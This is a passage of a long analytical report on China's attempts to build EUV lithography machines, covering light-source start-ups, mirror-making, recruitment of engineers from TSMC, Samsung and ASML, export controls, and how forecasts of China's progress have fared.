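Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, told foreign journalists in the autumn that China was developing its own EUV equipment, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). He gave no date. His statement publicly confirms that such work exists, but none of the details about Shenzhen.

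It is also unclear who else is involved. AI Futures Project cites a Financial Times report that SiCarrier has an EUV project called "Mount Everest", which may be part of the Shenzhen effort or separate from it. SMEE has filed a few EUV patents but has not yet established itself with much simpler machines.

Korean specialists suspect that some Chinese announcements have motives beyond reporting progress. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, said China may want to persuade the United States that US export controls are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University cited pressure on state-funded projects to show results. These motives fit the start-ups' public displays better than the Shenzhen project, which its managers tried to keep secret.

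### Langdao Silex and its 15 watts

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype light source at an industry fair in the autumn of 2026, without switching it on. Former members of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University founded the company in 2024, and its backers include an investment firm linked to SMIC, according to HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷*. The light source uses laser pulses and tin droplets, as ASML's does. Langdao claims an output of more than 15 W and over 100 hours of continuous running.

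On paper, 15 W is more than ASML's sources delivered in 2012. But ASML measures power at the intermediate focus, and Langdao does not say where it measures. The other figures it gives suggest an answer. Its laser produces 1,000 W and the plasma converts a little over 2% of that into usable EUV light:

1,000 W × 0.02 = 20 W

The 15 W is almost certainly the power at the plasma. For 15 W to reach the intermediate focus, the collector would have to deliver about three-quarters of all the light the plasma produces. No real collector delivers nearly that much, because it surrounds only part of the plasma and absorbs some of the light that hits it. Langdao has also not shown a complete collection system.

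ASML's 250 W source uses a laser of around 20,000 W with a conversion efficiency of 5.5%, so its plasma emits about 1,100 W, of which a little under a quarter reaches the intermediate focus. If the same share of Langdao's 15 W got there, it would be roughly 3 to 4 W, less than half of what ASML's demonstration tools had in 2007.

Even a true 15 W would print very slowly. Exposure time is roughly proportional to one over the power, so scaling down from ASML's newest machines gives

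220 × (15 ÷ 600) ≈ 6 wafers an hour

Scaling from the 2016 machines, which handled 75 wafers an hour at 80 W, gives about 14 wafers an hour. The difference is probably mainly because the resists needed different amounts of light. At 3 to 4 W, the rate would be one to four wafers an hour.

Langdao's staff expect to need three to five years to commercialise the source. They say the main tasks are increasing its power and making it stable over long periods, the same two that occupied ASML and Cymer for most of a decade. Langdao is also working on a more powerful source, but has so far only shown that the principle works. It says 90% of the prototype's components are Chinese, but not whether that is by number or by value.

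The light source may be more useful outside a scanner. Tom's Hardware suggests researchers could use it to develop resists, test mirrors and inspect masks, which all take far less light than printing wafers. China badly needs this work. According to AI Futures Project, Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV resists and make less than 1% even of the resists for KrF and ArF machines.

### Solid-state lasers in Shenzhen and Shanghai

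EUVIC Optics, also known as Shenzhen EuvLight Technology, is also developing a laser-plasma source, with several changes to ASML's design. It uses a solid-state laser, which produces its light in a crystal or glass, rather than ASML's carbon dioxide laser. Its collector consists of many small mirrors instead of one large one, which should be cheaper and easier to make, and its wider nozzles reduce the risk of clogging. Dexter reports that a flow of hydrogen and a film of carbon nanotubes protect the mirrors from tin.

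EUVIC's founder, Zhai Tianqi, says the company has built China's first engineering prototype of such a source. It is a tabletop device, according to TecnoAndroid's *EuvLight raccoglie 50 milioni di yuan per la luce EUV cinese*, and Zhai recommends it for inspecting chips and developing resists. No figure for the prototype's power is public. EUVIC recently raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million), roughly a thousandth of what three chipmakers committed to ASML in 2012.

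The Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics is studying the physics of using solid-state lasers to produce EUV light. Lin Nan, who used to head light source technology at ASML, leads the team. These lasers are smaller than carbon dioxide lasers and waste less electricity, but their shorter wavelength makes a denser plasma, which reabsorbs more of the EUV light.

Hu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics*, fired a solid-state laser at a block of tin and varied its intensity. At best, 3.42% of the laser energy became usable EUV light, compared with 5.5% to 6% in ASML's sources. 王, 胡 and colleagues (2025), in *延时可调的双波长激光与 Sn 靶作用的极紫外辐射特性*, fired a weaker green pulse before the main one to reshape the plasma. That raised the efficiency by 4% at one measuring angle and 18% at another. The larger gain would raise 3.42% to about 4%, still below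 ASML's sources.

zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese news site TMTPOST, called the institute's light source a major breakthrough. It is good laboratory work, but that is a big step away from a source. In the first experiment, a motorised stage moved the block so that each pulse hit fresh tin. A production source has to hit 50,000 flying droplets every second and keep its mirrors clean. Efficiency is also only one factor, since a very powerful solid-state laser could make up for a lower one.

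### The Changchun institute and the mirrors

According to one of Reuters' sources, the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics worked out how to bring EUV light into the Shenzhen prototype's optical system, which allowed the machine to start running in early 2025. The optics still need a lot of refinement, and it is not known who made the mirrors.

Zeiss needs months to make one of these mirrors. According to Hardwareluxx, the surface of its newest optics may deviate by no more than 20 picometres, about a tenth of the width of a silicon atom. Polishing a mirror this precisely requires measuring it just as precisely, so a manufacturer trying to catch up also has to develop the measuring instruments. Each layer of the coating then has to keep the same thickness across the whole curved surface.

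Zeiss and a German research institute were already making progress on these coatings in 2000, and their mirrors went into production machines in the 2010s. The Changchun institute's optics may be comparable to Zeiss's from around 2006 if they are good enough to print test patterns, but there is no public evidence that they are.

### Tsinghua's accelerator

Researchers at Tsinghua University want to generate EUV light without tin. Their method, steady-state microbunching, sends electrons around a ring and uses a laser to pack them into bunches shorter than the wavelength of EUV light. The electrons in each bunch then emit light in phase, so the power grows with the square of their number, rather than in direct proportion to it as it would if they emitted at random. Tight bunches could therefore produce a very strong beam.

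Such a source would produce no tin debris, and one ring might supply several scanners. But it would be a large building rather than a part of a machine, and if it stopped, every scanner connected to it would too. AI Futures Project reports that the researchers have received funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing, and considers the work early-stage.

The American start-up xLight is also developing an accelerator-based source, of a different type, and hopes to have a working prototype by 2028 (van Gerven, 2025, *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source*). ASML's European research programme considered accelerators around 1998, and the company still prefers tin plasma (Shilov, 2026, *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*). ASML has a large investment in tin to protect, so its preference doesn't prove that accelerators can't work. But Tsinghua's researchers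 have no proven design to follow, and a new source would not solve the problem with the mirrors.

### Positions on ASML's path

| Chinese effort | What it has | Nearest point on ASML's path |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen prototype | A complete machine that makes EUV light but no chips | Demonstration tools of 2006 |
| Langdao Silex | A source with 15 W, probably at the plasma | Before 2007 |
| EUVIC Optics | A tabletop source of unknown power | Before 2006 |
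| Shanghai institute | Experiments on solid tin | Before 2006, with a different laser |
| Changchun institute | Optical work for the Shenzhen prototype | 2000 to 2006 |
| Tsinghua University | A planned accelerator test site | Studies of around 1998 |

AI Futures Project compares the Shenzhen machine to the tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. The earlier date seems more suitable, because an ASML tool had made test chips by 2008. Even 2006 may be generous, since ASML was by then shipping tools to outside research centres and could order new parts from its suppliers whenever it needed them.

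### Which of ASML's years a follower can skip

A Chinese team can skip the years that ASML and its partners spent deciding what to build. In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams, and ASML worked on electron beams until 2001. Even after the industry chose EUV, ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel before it settled on tin, and electric discharges before lasers.

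Some of ASML's delays had little to do with technology. Improvements in DUV machines made EUV less urgent in the early 2000s, a slump in the chip market cut research budgets, and suppliers were reluctant to invest in parts they might never sell. China's suppliers have state money and know they have a customer. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China isn't starting from zero because commercial EUV already exists, and that only the timing is in question.

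China has already saved time by copying choices the industry made earlier. The industry took nine years to get from the 1997 consortium to ASML's demonstration tools. AI Futures Project dates China's serious effort to about 2021, which would mean roughly four years to the Shenzhen prototype, though with many foreign parts. But the choices a follower can copy come mostly at the start of a project, so China has probably used up much of this advantage. The industry spent the 13 years from 2006 to 2019 mainly on power, reliability and production, and that work is harder to shorten.

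EUVIC, Tsinghua and the Shanghai institute are also giving up part of the advantage by choosing designs that ASML has not proven. They may have good reason, since Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser is hard to buy and perhaps harder to copy, while China makes plenty of solid-state lasers. But each new design can fail in ways that nobody has documented.

Learning to make the mirrors is hard to speed up because published papers explain what a mirror has to achieve but omit much of what Zeiss's staff know about polishing and coating it. Former employees can pass on some of this knowledge, and stolen files might provide more, but the Chinese makers still have to build their own equipment and practise on it. When each mirror takes months, they get only a few attempts a year on each machine.

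Reliability takes time for a similar reason. Engineers need about a year to confirm that a collector lasts a year, and if it fails and they change the design, they have to restart the test. Running several machines in parallel would help, but Shenzhen apparently has only one. Better software could reduce the number of experiments. AI Futures Project expects AI systems to help with simulation and with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, but to speed up physical tests much less.

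The fab's engineers then have to learn to use the machine. Samsung received its NXE:3100 nine years before it sold products with EUV-made chips, and TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that a TSMC director called them "one team". SMIC has never run an EUV machine. Its low yields will make it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a bad wafer. SMIC would also need EUV masks and resists, whose leading suppliers are mostly Japanese, and instruments to inspect the masks.

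Some of this learning could happen early if SMIC's engineers joined the tests in Shenzhen, as TSMC's did with ASML's machines. But the project's secrecy makes this harder. Reuters reports that teams inside Huawei do not know what other teams are doing. An engineer who sees a defect on a wafer may not be allowed to ask the people who built the mirrors about it.

Foreign parts let the team test a complete machine much sooner than if it waited for Chinese suppliers to finish developing their own components. But salvaged parts cannot supply a production line, so Chinese versions will have to replace them one by one. Each replacement can change the machine's vibration, heat or alignment, and the engineers will then have to spend time repeating some reliability tests.

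## Recruiting engineers from leading firms

Chinese chip companies have hired many people from the firms they are trying to catch up with. A former TSMC research director runs SMIC's advanced processes, engineers from Qimonda, Micron and Samsung went to CXMT, and ASML veterans helped build the EUV prototype in Shenzhen. Recruits seem to have made the most difference where a company already had machines, money and staff who could learn from them, though estimates of how many years they saved are mostly guesswork.

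### What documents leave out

The recipe for an etching step lists gases, pressure, power and time. A fab can follow it exactly and still ruin wafers, because residue builds up on the chamber walls and slowly changes the result, and two machines of the same model etch slightly differently. An engineer who has run the step for years may see dead chips around the edge of a wafer and know which part to replace first. People gain this tacit knowledge by doing the work, and documents do not capture it.

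Even an organisation that once had such knowledge can lose it. In the 1980s the United States made a material for nuclear warheads codenamed Fogbank. When it needed more, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. Making it again took ten years and over $90 million.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, use Fogbank to argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. Copying is quicker than inventing only if the follower can use foreign know-how without first building up a specialised industry, and if that know-how leaks out before the product is obsolete. Complexity works against both. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and any two parts may interfere with each other:

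possible pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 parts has 45 billion. An EUV machine has 100,000 parts, which makes five billion pairs. Most of these pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany took three to five years to match Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought, although it had little experience of building advanced warships. China's stealth fighter was still inferior to the American F-22 some 20 years after work on it began, despite extensive cyber espionage. They also doubt that a single defector can help much. Fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so any one F-35 engineer knows only a fraction of what a country would need to copy it.

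Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues replied formally to the article in the same journal, in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), and the political scientist Robert Farley responded more informally in The Diplomat (2019). Farley's objections matter more for chips. He argues that complexity is not the only thing that stops technology from spreading, because export controls, patents and arms treaties do too. He also says that Gilli and Gilli pay little attention to the arms trade, through which countries share technology willingly. Farley and the two Gillis also disagreed about whether a battleship and a stealth fighter are comparable, and Gilli and Gilli defended the comparison in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

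Suppliers willingly share know-how much more often in chipmaking than in stealth fighters. Chinese fabs bought most of their machines legally, and heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* notes that ASML's own engineers help customers set up and maintain its machines. SMIC could therefore learn much from its suppliers. The argument about complexity applies better to EUV machines, because China cannot buy them.

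Gilli and Gilli also write that people share tacit knowledge best face to face, and that anyone copying a technology needs access to the people who did the work. If one engineer knows too little, the obvious answer is to hire a team.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung

Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC for 17 years and was an inventor on its patents for transistors with fins. In 2003 the Taiwanese government honoured TSMC's researchers for a process that overtook IBM's, and ranked Liang's contribution second, behind that of his boss, Chiang Shang-yi. When Chiang retired in 2006, TSMC promoted two other people and moved Liang to a programme for older technologies. He resigned in early 2009.

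*The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) uses confidential court documents to describe Liang's move from TSMC to Samsung. By August 2009 he was a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, part of the Samsung group. He taught one three-hour course a week but spent 340 of the next 630 days in the country. A law firm working for TSMC found that he was teaching at Samsung's in-house university, inside its factory complex, and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. He had assured TSMC that he would not join Samsung. In July 2011, two months after TSMC paid him the last of the shares it had held back, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's logic-chip division. Chen counts five former TSMC colleagues who went with him, while a video essay published by Business Next, a Taiwanese media company, gives the number as 10 to 20.

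Samsung had licensed its process technology from IBM and was struggling to move from 28 nm to 20 nm. According to Business Next, Liang persuaded the company to skip 20 nm and go straight to 14 nm transistors with fins. Samsung began mass production in December 2014, at least six months before TSMC's equivalent, and won a large share of Apple's next phone processor. TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, admitted that his company had fallen a little behind.

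TSMC had sued Liang in late 2011. Its main technical evidence was a report by outside experts who examined four generations of chips under electron microscopes. Samsung's 65 nm chips looked like IBM's, but its 45, 32 and 28 nm chips looked more and more like TSMC's, with seven key process areas almost identical. The experts thought it might be impossible to tell the two companies' 14 and 16 nm products apart by structure alone.

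TSMC commissioned that report for its lawsuit, and the similarities could also have arisen because the companies bought machines from the same suppliers and could take each other's chips apart. But examining a finished chip under a microscope reveals the shape of its structures and little about how to make them, so copying from samples alone seems unlikely to explain how fast Samsung moved.

The courts ruled on what Liang could disclose and whether he could work for Samsung, not on whether he had closed the gap. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a law firm's summary, sets out the rulings. The first court forbade Liang to disclose TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff, but let him work for Samsung because his non-compete agreement had expired in February 2011. In May 2014 the appeal judges barred him from working for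 Samsung until the end of 2015, largely because of the university's ties to the company. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in August 2015. The South China Morning Post writes that the Supreme Court found Liang had handed over trade secrets, but the court's spokesman, quoted in CIO's *TSMC wins case in trade secret battle with Samsung*, described only what Liang must not do in future.

By the time of the final ruling, Samsung had been making 14 nm chips for eight months and the ban on Liang had four months left to run. TSMC still recovered. It put a huge research effort into the next three nodes and was the only maker of Apple's 2016 phone processor, so any lead Liang gave Samsung lasted about a year.

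### Liang Mong-song at SMIC

SMIC had relied on recruits from the start. Its founder, Richard Chang, hired a team of TSMC engineers in 2000, according to Verdict. TSMC later examined SMIC's chips, found them nearly identical to its own, and won a lawsuit in the United States over patents and trade secrets. Hiring from TSMC had got SMIC into production quickly, but after the lawsuit SMIC stayed on older processes for years.

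SMIC's new chairman tried again, recruiting Chiang in 2016 and Liang in 2017. According to Business Next, Liang joined on the condition that he could choose 200 Taiwanese and South Korean engineers to bring with him, and SMIC's recruiters spent over a year in a hotel in Hsinchu, TSMC's home town, signing them up.

| Liang's position | Company and process | Date | TSMC's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
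| Teaching Samsung staff | Samsung, 45 to 28 nm | 2009 to 2011 | 28 nm, 2011 |
| At Samsung from July 2011 | Samsung, 14 nm | December 2014 | 16 nm, 2015 |
| Not yet at SMIC | SMIC, 28 nm | February 2016 | 28 nm, 2011 |
| At SMIC from 2017 | SMIC, 14 nm | Late 2019 | 16 nm, 2015 |
| At SMIC | SMIC, 7 nm mining chip | 2021 | 7 nm, 2018 |
| At SMIC | SMIC, 7 nm phone processor | 2023 | 7 nm, 2018 |

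Liang threatened to resign from SMIC in December 2020 after it brought Chiang back as vice-chairman without consulting him. In his letter to the board, quoted in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he claimed that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, and that most companies would need over ten.

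The dates support a more modest claim. TSMC took about seven years to get from 28 nm to 7 nm production, and it had to develop everything first. SMIC took five years to get from its 28 nm process to a small 7 nm mining chip, and seven years to reach a phone processor. SMIC was about five years behind TSMC before Liang came, four years behind at 14 nm, and five years behind again at 7 nm.

Keeping pace was still an achievement, given that GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that could buy any machine it wanted, gave up on 7 nm in 2018, and Taiwan's UMC stopped at 14 nm. Many people at SMIC also wanted to stop pursuing smaller nodes. Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020) reports that observers thought Liang's pursuit of the smallest nodes was increasingly impractical after the American sanctions, and that major shareholders had suggested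 combining several simpler chips in one package instead. Liang had little interest in that. Perhaps his largest contribution was insisting on 7 nm when a cautious manager would have dropped it.

SMIC evidently thought Liang hard to replace. After he threatened to leave, it raised his pay to well over $1 million and bought him a home worth $3.4 million, according to Wccftech's *China's Top Chipmaker SMIC Loses Vice Chairman*. Fortune (2021) described the dispute as a sign of how heavily mainland chipmakers depend on engineers from Taiwan. Liang stayed and is still co-chief executive at 74.

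### ASML's former employees

In 2019 the Chinese government began a recruitment drive for chip specialists working abroad. Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, the Reuters investigation that revealed the Shenzhen machine, cites policy documents that promised recruits help with buying a home and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan or more (at least about $420,000). Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands said Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

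The Shenzhen team includes Chinese-born engineers and scientists who recently retired from ASML. Retired people make good targets because they know a great deal and have less of a career to lose. One veteran received a generous bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside the facility he recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases, and managers told him to call them by those aliases. Potkin's sources say that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML employees.

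That judgement comes from inside the project, and nobody has published a list of who did what. But it fits the machine's strengths and weaknesses. ASML's main skill is making parts from thousands of suppliers work together, and the Shenzhen team did assemble a machine that makes EUV light. The machine's worst problem is its mirrors. ASML buys its own mirrors from Zeiss, so someone who spent 20 years at ASML may know exactly what a mirror has to do without knowing how to polish one.

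ASML also lets only selected employees see information about its EUV machines, so each recruit probably knows only part of the machine. China would need to recruit from several ASML departments, and from Zeiss and Trumpf.

Lin Nan, the best-known recruit, used to head light source technology at ASML. His group at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Asia Times says instead that he is at Beihang University in Beijing, and that his team is one of two Chinese teams working on light sources in parallel. It is unclear whether he is involved in the Shenzhen machine.

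The group's eight patents show that it is active, but not how close it is to a usable light source. The sources in its published experiments were still much less efficient than ASML's. Patents are also public, so a group might choose not to file one for work it wants to keep secret.

In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer from China whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. The defendant filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with Chinese government support. Reuters could not establish whether ASML has taken legal action against anyone in China's lithography programme.

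### Samsung's engineers and CXMT

South Korea has gone further than the Netherlands by imprisoning people. In February 2025 a court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process to CXMT, which he had joined in 2016. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people, including former Samsung staff, over Samsung's DRAM technology. They allege that one researcher copied hundreds of process steps by hand before he left, which would have avoided a digital trail.

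Handwritten notes can record the temperatures, gases and times used in a process, but they are much less useful to a company with nobody who has run it. CXMT had hired people with that experience, and having both the notes and the people probably helped it more than either would have alone.

CXMT still did not catch up quickly, and its DDR5 chip was more than five years behind the leaders in 2025. The gap might well have grown without the Korean engineers, but hiring them did not bring CXMT anything like Samsung's rise in the 1980s.

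### Hongxin and what recruits need around them

Chiang's career casts doubt on the idea that one brilliant person can transform a company. He had run research at TSMC, had about 45 years in the industry, and was Liang's boss. After his first spell at SMIC, he became chief executive of Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC), the foundry that pledged its new ASML machine to a bank. Patterson (2020) reports in *SMIC Management Team Undergoes Shakeup* that he resigned about a month before rejoining SMIC, and that Hongxin had run out of cash. Hongxin had not yet begun production.

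Chiang could contribute almost nothing there because the company had no production to improve. SMIC had fabs, customers, imported machines and thousands of engineers when Liang arrived. Samsung had all that and far more money. Gilli and Gilli use the term "absorptive capacity" for the laboratories, equipment, skilled workers and past experience that let an organisation use what it learns from outside.

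Well-known recruits could not make up for missing equipment either. Business Next says Liang and Chiang used their connections to try to buy an EUV machine from ASML, and that the US government blocked the sale. Wccftech links Chiang's second departure from SMIC, in November 2021, to his failure to obtain advanced equipment.

Two men and three companies are a small sample, and Hongxin's finances might have ruined it whoever ran it. Still, money, working machines and local engineers all seem to have been necessary. Liang's 200 recruits made up at most a tenth of the team of 2,000 he described in his letter, so people SMIC already had or hired locally must have done most of the work.

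### Dead ends, production faults and training

Recruits who have already developed a process know which approaches failed, and companies rarely publish their failures. The clearest example is Liang's advice to Samsung to skip 20 nm. At SMIC he argued that the company had spent too long on 28 nm and should move on to 14 nm. TSMC argued in court that Liang could save Samsung time and money by telling it which direction to take, even without revealing a secret. Recruits probably save less time on EUV machines, because published papers already describe the largest failed approaches, such as using xenon instead of tin, though not smaller ones, such as a nozzle design that clogs after a week.

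Production faults leave better evidence, because fabs measure yield. Business Next reports that SMIC's yield at 28 nm rose from 60% to over 80% after Liang joined. The simple yield formula turns these figures into the average number of fatal defects per chip:

defects per chip = −ln(Y)

A yield of 60% means an average of 0.51 fatal defects per chip, and a yield of 80% means 0.22, so SMIC removed more than half of its fatal defects. UMC reportedly had a yield of 98% on its own 28 nm process, or 0.02 defects per chip. If the chips were the same size, SMIC still had 11 times as many defects as UMC. Yields usually rise in the first years of a process anyway, so the whole improvement can't be credited to Liang's team. SMIC reportedly reached 95% at 14 nm, which looks more impressive, but nobody has said how large those chips were.

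Training engineers is slower than recruiting them and harder to observe, but it determines how much skill remains when the recruits leave. Liang left Samsung in 2015, yet in 2019 the company was still one of the first two to sell products with EUV-made chips, so his students and colleagues had evidently kept or built enough skill to continue without him. SMIC has not faced this test because Liang is still there. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate that shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90% of their best productivity. If chip engineers need a similar time, the people Liang's team began training in 2017 reached that level only recently.

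Secrecy at the Shenzhen project makes training harder because it prevents the casual conversations through which people usually pick up such knowledge. Having the 100 or so graduates take components apart may be an attempt to pass some of it on.

### Can anyone estimate the years saved?

No public study appears to have measured how much recruiting engineers from leading firms helps close the gap. The number of recruits is also unclear. The South China Morning Post reports that hundreds of chip professionals moved from Taiwan to the mainland. CSET estimated that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers outside China, and that few of them returned but those who did often got top jobs. A proper study would use patents to track inventors who changed companies, then compare the firms that hired them with similar firms that hired nobody. Secret projects, false names and unpublished processes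 make that very hard here.

Little evidence supports claims that recruiting engineers saves many years. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) says that reverse-engineering an EUV machine without the recruits would have taken decades, but gives no evidence. Liang implies in his letter that he saved SMIC at least seven years, but he wrote it while arguing with his board. AI Futures Project lists recruitment among several things that could speed China up, but gives no figure for it. Seven experts whom CSET surveyed in 2021 rated talent as the most important bottleneck for Chinese toolmakers, but that ranking doesn't measure how many years recruitment could save.

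Rough limits are possible in some cases:

- Samsung: it skipped one generation, which usually takes about two years, and beat TSMC by at least six months. A saving of one to two years seems reasonable.
- SMIC: Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, had still not begun mass production at 7 nm in August 2026, at least five years after SMIC's first chip. SMIC was also larger and had more advanced fabs, so five years is too high for the recruits alone. If SMIC could have found another capable leader, the saving might be only a year or two.
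- The Shenzhen machine: the team needed roughly four years to reach a stage that took the industry nine. The recruits share the credit for those five years with published research and salvaged foreign parts.

All of these savings come early, when a company is choosing a direction or building its first working version. Recruits from TSMC can also shorten the later work on yield, because TSMC has already done it. Former ASML engineers know how ASML made its machines reliable, but they cannot shorten the endurance tests.

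### Restrictions on engineers' work

The American rules of October 2022 barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC within days, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. CSIS thinks the loss of American experts also held back Chinese toolmakers' research spending. But YMTC went on to produce a denser chip, and Gerald Yin, the founder of the etching company AMEC, gave up his American citizenship and stayed in his job.

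The rule does not cover most of the people in these cases. Liang's team came from Taiwan and South Korea, and ASML's veterans worked in the Netherlands. Potkin's sources also say that China has given passports to some naturalised citizens of other countries and let them keep their other nationality, although Chinese law forbids dual nationality. An American citizen who worked on advanced chips in China would still be breaking US law, but would be hard to find if he used a false name.

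Taiwan has become much stricter since the Liang case, the first in which its courts stopped an executive from joining a competitor after a non-compete agreement had expired. Chinese companies need permission to recruit in Taiwan, and in March 2025 investigators accused SMIC of hiring there through a subsidiary registered in Samoa. The New York Times' *Taiwan Invokes National Security Law to Protect TSMC Trade Secrets* describes an investigation of Lo Wei-jen, a senior TSMC researcher who left for the American company Intel. TSMC also tries to act before rivals can use leaked technology. According to DV Hardware, TSMC said it would put the Chinese foundry HLMC on notice after a suspected leak of its 28 nm technology to HLMC.

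The Dutch government has done less. In December 2025 its defence ministry was still developing rules that would make "knowledge institutions" screen staff who work with sensitive technology. Screening newcomers would not stop a retired ASML engineer from moving to Shenzhen. ASML says it cannot control where former employees work, European privacy law limits how far it can track them, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a China specialist who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

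Courts can punish an engineer for taking documents, and sometimes for breaking a contract, but the engineer still knows which experiments failed. Courts are also slow; the Samsung manager went to prison nine years after he joined CXMT. There is little evidence that any of these measures has reduced the number of people who move, partly because nobody published a reliable count beforehand.

Tighter export rules could even increase the flow of engineers to China. American law treats showing controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in California. CSET wants the government to apply this rule more sparingly and process licences faster, because a Chinese engineer who cannot get permission to work on advanced machines in the United States has a good reason to go home.

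## How forecasts of China's progress have fared

Whether an export ban is worthwhile depends partly on how long China would need to replace the banned machines. Officials, companies and researchers have published estimates since at least 2021. Many of the best-known estimates are too vague to judge or cover dates that haven't arrived. Among the rest, outsiders mostly underestimated what Chinese firms could do with imported machines, while predictions that Chinese-built lithography machines would arrive soon were premature.

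### Forecasts too vague to score

CSET surveyed seven experts in 2021. According to AI Futures Project, it asked when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. "Internationally competitive" is ambiguous, so nobody can say for certain whether such a forecast came true. A Chinese firm that sold cheap machines for making old chips around the world might count, while one that made good immersion machines only for SMIC might not.

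CSET's own analysis has held up better. It said that catching up in chipmaking equipment would be very hard but not impossible. It did not identify how long this would take, but it listed five things that catching up would depend on: foreign components, subsidies, copied designs, know-how from foreign firms' staff, and fabs willing to test Chinese machines. The Shenzhen EUV team has since used the first four, and Huawei has helped provide the fifth for immersion machines.

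Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Shilov added in *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* that Chinese firms might copy ASML's less advanced DUV machines much more easily than its best ones. Fouquet's figure is hard to check because the gap depends on what one compares. SMIC's N+3 chips came about five years after TSMC's equivalent. The first Chinese immersion machine reached a fab 21 years after ASML's first, and the Chinese EUV prototype resembles tools that ASML shipped 17 to 19 years earlier.

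In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. That December, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had already finished a prototype machine by the time he spoke. Fouquet may well be right if he meant a machine that can print chips in a fab all year. ASML also has a reason to reassure investors that no rival is close.

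### What people expected of SMIC and Huawei

American rules give some idea of what officials thought they could prevent. The December 2020 rules targeted SMIC's work at 10 nm and below, but a 7 nm mining chip made by SMIC went on sale the next year. The October 2022 rules set the limit for logic chips at 14 to 16 nm, three months after TechInsights had reported on the 7 nm chip. These rules did not hold SMIC to the intended limits, although a rule isn't quite a forecast, since officials may aim for more than they expect to achieve.

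Some analysts of the phone market did much better. In July 2023 three research firms told Reuters that Huawei would soon return to 5G phones with chips from SMIC. One expected a yield below 50% and sales of two to four million phones, and another thought sales could reach ten million. Huawei released the Mate 60 the following month, and most later estimates of SMIC's yield have been below 50%. In September, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told Congress she had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale". She did not define scale, so her statement is as hard to score as Fouquet's.

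In May 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, and the Boston Consulting Group projected that China would have 2% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm in 2032. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade body, put world capacity at 7 nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and expected 1.4 million in 2028, which suggests nearly a million at the end of 2025. Estimates of Chinese capacity around then range from 20,000 to 45,000, so China's share was

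20,000 ÷ 970,000 ≈ 2% or 45,000 ÷ 970,000 ≈ 5%

China had therefore reached the projected share about six years early, or more than doubled it. The 2032 figure could still be right if other countries expand faster than China, but SMIC's plans make that unlikely.

The US forecast of Huawei's output was much clearer. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues later estimated shipments of 805,000, about four times as many. But Huawei could have made all of those chips with dies it had obtained from TSMC. So although Kessler's figure greatly underestimated how many chips Huawei could supply, it may have been roughly right for how many SMIC could make.

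### RAND's experts and its crowd

In October 2024 RAND, an American think tank, posted two much more precise questions on its public forecasting site. They were about whether an organisation based in China would produce two kinds of photolithography machine, DUV (ArFi) and EUV. The terms are in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) and *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024).

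| Machine | Minimum speed | Deadline | Crowd's final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 140 wafers an hour | Before 1 January 2026 | 37% |
| EUV | 90 wafers an hour | Before 1 January 2030 | 45% |

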